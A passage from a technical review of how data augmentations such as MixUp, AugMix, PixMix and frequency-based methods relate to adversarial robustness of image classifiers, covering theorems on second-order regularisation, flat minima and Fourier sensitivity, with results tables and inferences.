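The losses they consider are linear in the label. Training on a label that is 80% cat and 20% truck is therefore the same, on average, as using "cat" 80% of the time and "truck" 20%. Each blend then counts as an altered copy of the image whose label it received, usually the more visible one. Expanding the loss to second order in the step gives

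$$L_{\mathrm{mix}} \approx L_{\mathrm{std}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3$$

R₁ and R₂ depend on the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, and R₃ depends on the output's curvature. R₂ penalises steep slopes in the directions in which the training images differ. An attacker needs steep slopes, so R₂ is connected to robustness.

The main theorem makes this precise for two-class networks with ReLU activations. For weights that classify every training image correctly, it states that

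$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{mix}} \ge \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mix}}\sqrt d,\,(x_i,y_i)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{mix}} = R\,c_x\,\mathbb E[1-\lambda]$$

Here ℓ̃_adv is the loss under an l2 attack of the given size, and the tildes mark second-order approximations. The same bound covers l-infinity attacks of size ε_mix. The factor c_x is a lower bound on an image's l2 norm divided by √d, and R is the smallest absolute cosine between any training image and the gradient at that image. The last factor is the average weight, in the mix, of the image whose label was not used. For MixUp with parameter α, it equals α / (2α + 1).

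The protected radius ε_mix can be very small. Zhang and colleagues measured R at about 0.06 after training a small network on 100 artificial data points. If a CIFAR-10 network had the same R, with c_x = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, MixUp would protect against changes of about 1.1/255 with α = 0.2 and 2.9/255 with α = 1.4. R could easily be smaller for photographs, because a gradient in 3,072 dimensions can be almost perpendicular to the image.

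Zhang and colleagues tested the approximation on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, where it stayed close to the true MixUp loss. They also attacked SVHN networks with FGSM, and the network trained with MixUp kept much more accuracy than the one trained normally. Neither test involved a multi-step attack. They wrote that MixUp alone can help against small, usually single-step attacks, and left combining it with adversarial training to future work.

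The theorem is therefore compatible with MixUp's weak results in adversarial training. Adversarial training already lowers the loss under attacks of 8/255, so an indirect penalty aimed at much smaller attacks adds little. A second-order approximation may also miss some of how the network's output changes between the clean image and one attacked at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't rule out Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' finding that MixUp made ordinary networks easier to attack even at 1/255, although this apparent conflict is sharper. The theorem only puts an upper limit on a MixUp network's adversarial loss on training images. It doesn't show that an ordinary network has a higher loss, and it doesn't cover accuracy on test images.

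Another part of the same paper better fits the earlier finding that MixUp reduced robust overfitting. For certain linear models, Zhang and colleagues proved that MixUp's penalty limits the difference between training and test loss, and that this limit depends on how many independent directions the data vary in rather than on the number of input values. The theorem doesn't extend to CutMix, because pasting in part of another image changes some pixels by the full difference between the two images rather than by a small step.

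### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the trained weights barely raise the loss. Adversarial weight perturbation, which favours flat minima, improved robustness in several of the earlier experiments. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) argues that some augmentations also lead to flat minima.

Their main condition is that augmentation must be able to produce every image within some distance γ of the original:

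$$P_A(x+\delta \mid x) > 0 \quad\text{for all } \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \gamma,\ \text{with } \gamma>0$$

They then relate changes in the image to changes in the weights. To first order, a change Δ in the weights has the same effect on the output as a change δ in the image if

$$J_\theta\,\Delta = J_x\,\delta$$

where J_θ and J_x contain the output's derivatives with respect to the weights and the pixels. If the network has zero loss on all images within γ of each training image, the loss also stays at zero for all weight changes up to a size b, with

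$$b \ge \gamma \Big/ \max_x\left(\frac{\sigma^\theta_{\max}}{\sigma^x_{\min}}\right)$$

The two σ values are the largest singular value of J_θ, which measures how strongly the output can respond to the weights, and the smallest singular value of J_x, which measures how weakly it can respond to the image. Yoo and Yoon measured 52.56 and 0.20 on CIFAR-100, a ratio of 263. Augmentation that covered every image within 0.1 of the original would therefore guarantee flatness only for weight changes up to about 0.0004.

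Their second theorem is that the least flat solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the least flat one without it. The least flat solution without augmentation has b = 0, because a network could in principle have zero loss on the training images and nowhere else. The theorem therefore compares only worst cases and doesn't establish which solution training will find.

Yoo and Yoon counted how many augmented images lie close to their originals, to see which augmentations meet the condition. They tested AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix (which mixes other pictures into the image), and DeepAugment and StyleAug (which use image-to-image networks to change its style). The table gives the share of augmented CIFAR-100 images within an l2 distance of 0.1 of their originals, and error rates for networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images have noise, blur, fog and similar defects.

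| Augmentation | Copies within 0.1 | Error, corrupted images | Error, l2 attack | Error, l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | – | 30.54% | 77.67% | 98.48% |
| AugMix | 2.02% | 15.24% | 70.68% | 99.57% |
| RandAugment | 0.61% | 19.65% | 76.30% | 99.86% |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 10.57% | 65.24% | 99.46% |
| DeepAugment | 0.00% | 31.92% | 91.07% | 100.00% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 30.50% | 91.13% | 99.97% |

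Yoo and Yoon conclude that AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix meet the condition on CIFAR, but DeepAugment and StyleAug don't. On ImageNet, DeepAugment meets it too. The theory excludes MixUp because MixUp changes the labels, and it would exclude CutMix for the same reason.

Probably none of the five augmentations strictly meets the condition, which requires being able to produce every image near the original rather than only some of them. A rotation varies only one number, and a chain of such operations varies a few more, so their results cover a tiny part of a space with 3,072 dimensions. Independent random noise on every pixel would meet the condition. The share of RandAugment's copies within a distance of 0.01 of the original is almost the same as the share within 0.1, which suggests that nearly all of its close copies are unaltered images.

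The results for attacks only partly support the theory. On CIFAR-10, the three augmentations with close copies all lowered the success of a 20-step l2 PGD attack with a budget of 0.5. However, PixMix lowered it most, even though it has far fewer close copies than AugMix. Under seven-step PGD at 8/255, all five augmentations left the network slightly less robust than ordinary training did. On Tiny-ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix also increased the error under an l2 attack with a smaller budget.

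Yoo and Yoon also combined AugMix with adversarial training on FGSM examples. The combination reached flatter minima on all three of their measures, and it lowered the error under the l2 attack from 69.24% to 62.86%. But the error under the l-infinity attack rose from 94.55% to 98.40%, so flatter minima didn't ensure better robustness here. The baseline's 94.55% error suggests that FGSM training had largely failed to make the model robust to multi-step attacks, so this isn't a fair test of AugMix with full adversarial training.

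Their bound on test error explains why this can happen. One of its terms measures the difference between the original and target images as the largest gap between any event's probability in one set and its probability in the other. Attacked images can carry a pattern that ordinary photographs almost never contain, which brings this term close to 1. The bound then allows an error rate of almost 100%, no matter how flat the minimum is.

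### Spatial frequencies

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry slow changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies carry fine texture and most of the energy in pixel noise. In 2019, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, investigated which frequencies networks are sensitive to. They added one wave pattern U at a time to CIFAR-10 images X:

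$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The indices i and j set the frequency, v sets the strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones.

The same trade-off appears with common image defects. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity.

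| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% |

Noise and many kinds of blur mainly change high frequencies, while fog and contrast mainly change low ones. AutoAugment improved accuracy on all four defects, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the comparison fair.

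Frequency alone doesn't determine what a network learns from an augmentation. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as fog. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

Removing high frequencies doesn't stop an attacker either. The changes PGD made to images to fool an ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural images do, but an attacker who searches among low frequencies will also find errors. Against an adversarially trained network, PGD's changes were already mostly at low frequencies.

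*HybridAugment++* (2023) builds an augmentation on this line of work. It aims to reduce a network's reliance on high frequencies and to make it rely more on phase than on amplitude. For each frequency u, the transform of an image is

$$F(u) = A(u)\,e^{i\phi(u)}$$

The amplitude A is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ is its position, which largely determines where outlines appear. The paper reports adversarial results that match or beat those of earlier methods, along with good clean accuracy and robustness to corruption.

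None of this work tested blurring, posterising and colour changes separately as augmentations for adversarial training, so the following is inference. Blurring removes high frequencies, so it should push a network towards low ones. Adversarial training already does this, so blurring probably adds little. This fits Rebuffi and colleagues' result for the sharpness operation, which can blur an image slightly. It scored close to the median of the operations they tested.

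This also weakens the argument for preserving all low-level features, because adversarial training makes a network rely less on the high frequencies that make up fine texture.

Posterising creates false edges, but most of the change it makes to an image is uniform darkening, which has the lowest possible frequency. If pixel values are evenly spread, rounding them down to 2 bits darkens them by 31.5 levels on average, with a standard deviation of about 18.5. The uniform darkening accounts for about three quarters of the total squared change. Brightness changes can darken an image at least as much and did no harm in the same experiment, so the frequency of the change doesn't explain why coarse posterising was harmful.

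Phase fits the results for the tonal operations better. Apart from clipping, changing the brightness multiplies every amplitude by the same factor and leaves every phase unchanged. Changing the contrast does the same at every frequency except zero, which represents the average brightness. Invert keeps the amplitude at every nonzero frequency but shifts the phase by half a cycle. If robust networks depend on phase, invert should do more harm than brightness or contrast, which is what Rebuffi and colleagues found. But phase can't explain why brightness and contrast lowered robust accuracy in Addepalli and colleagues' experiment.
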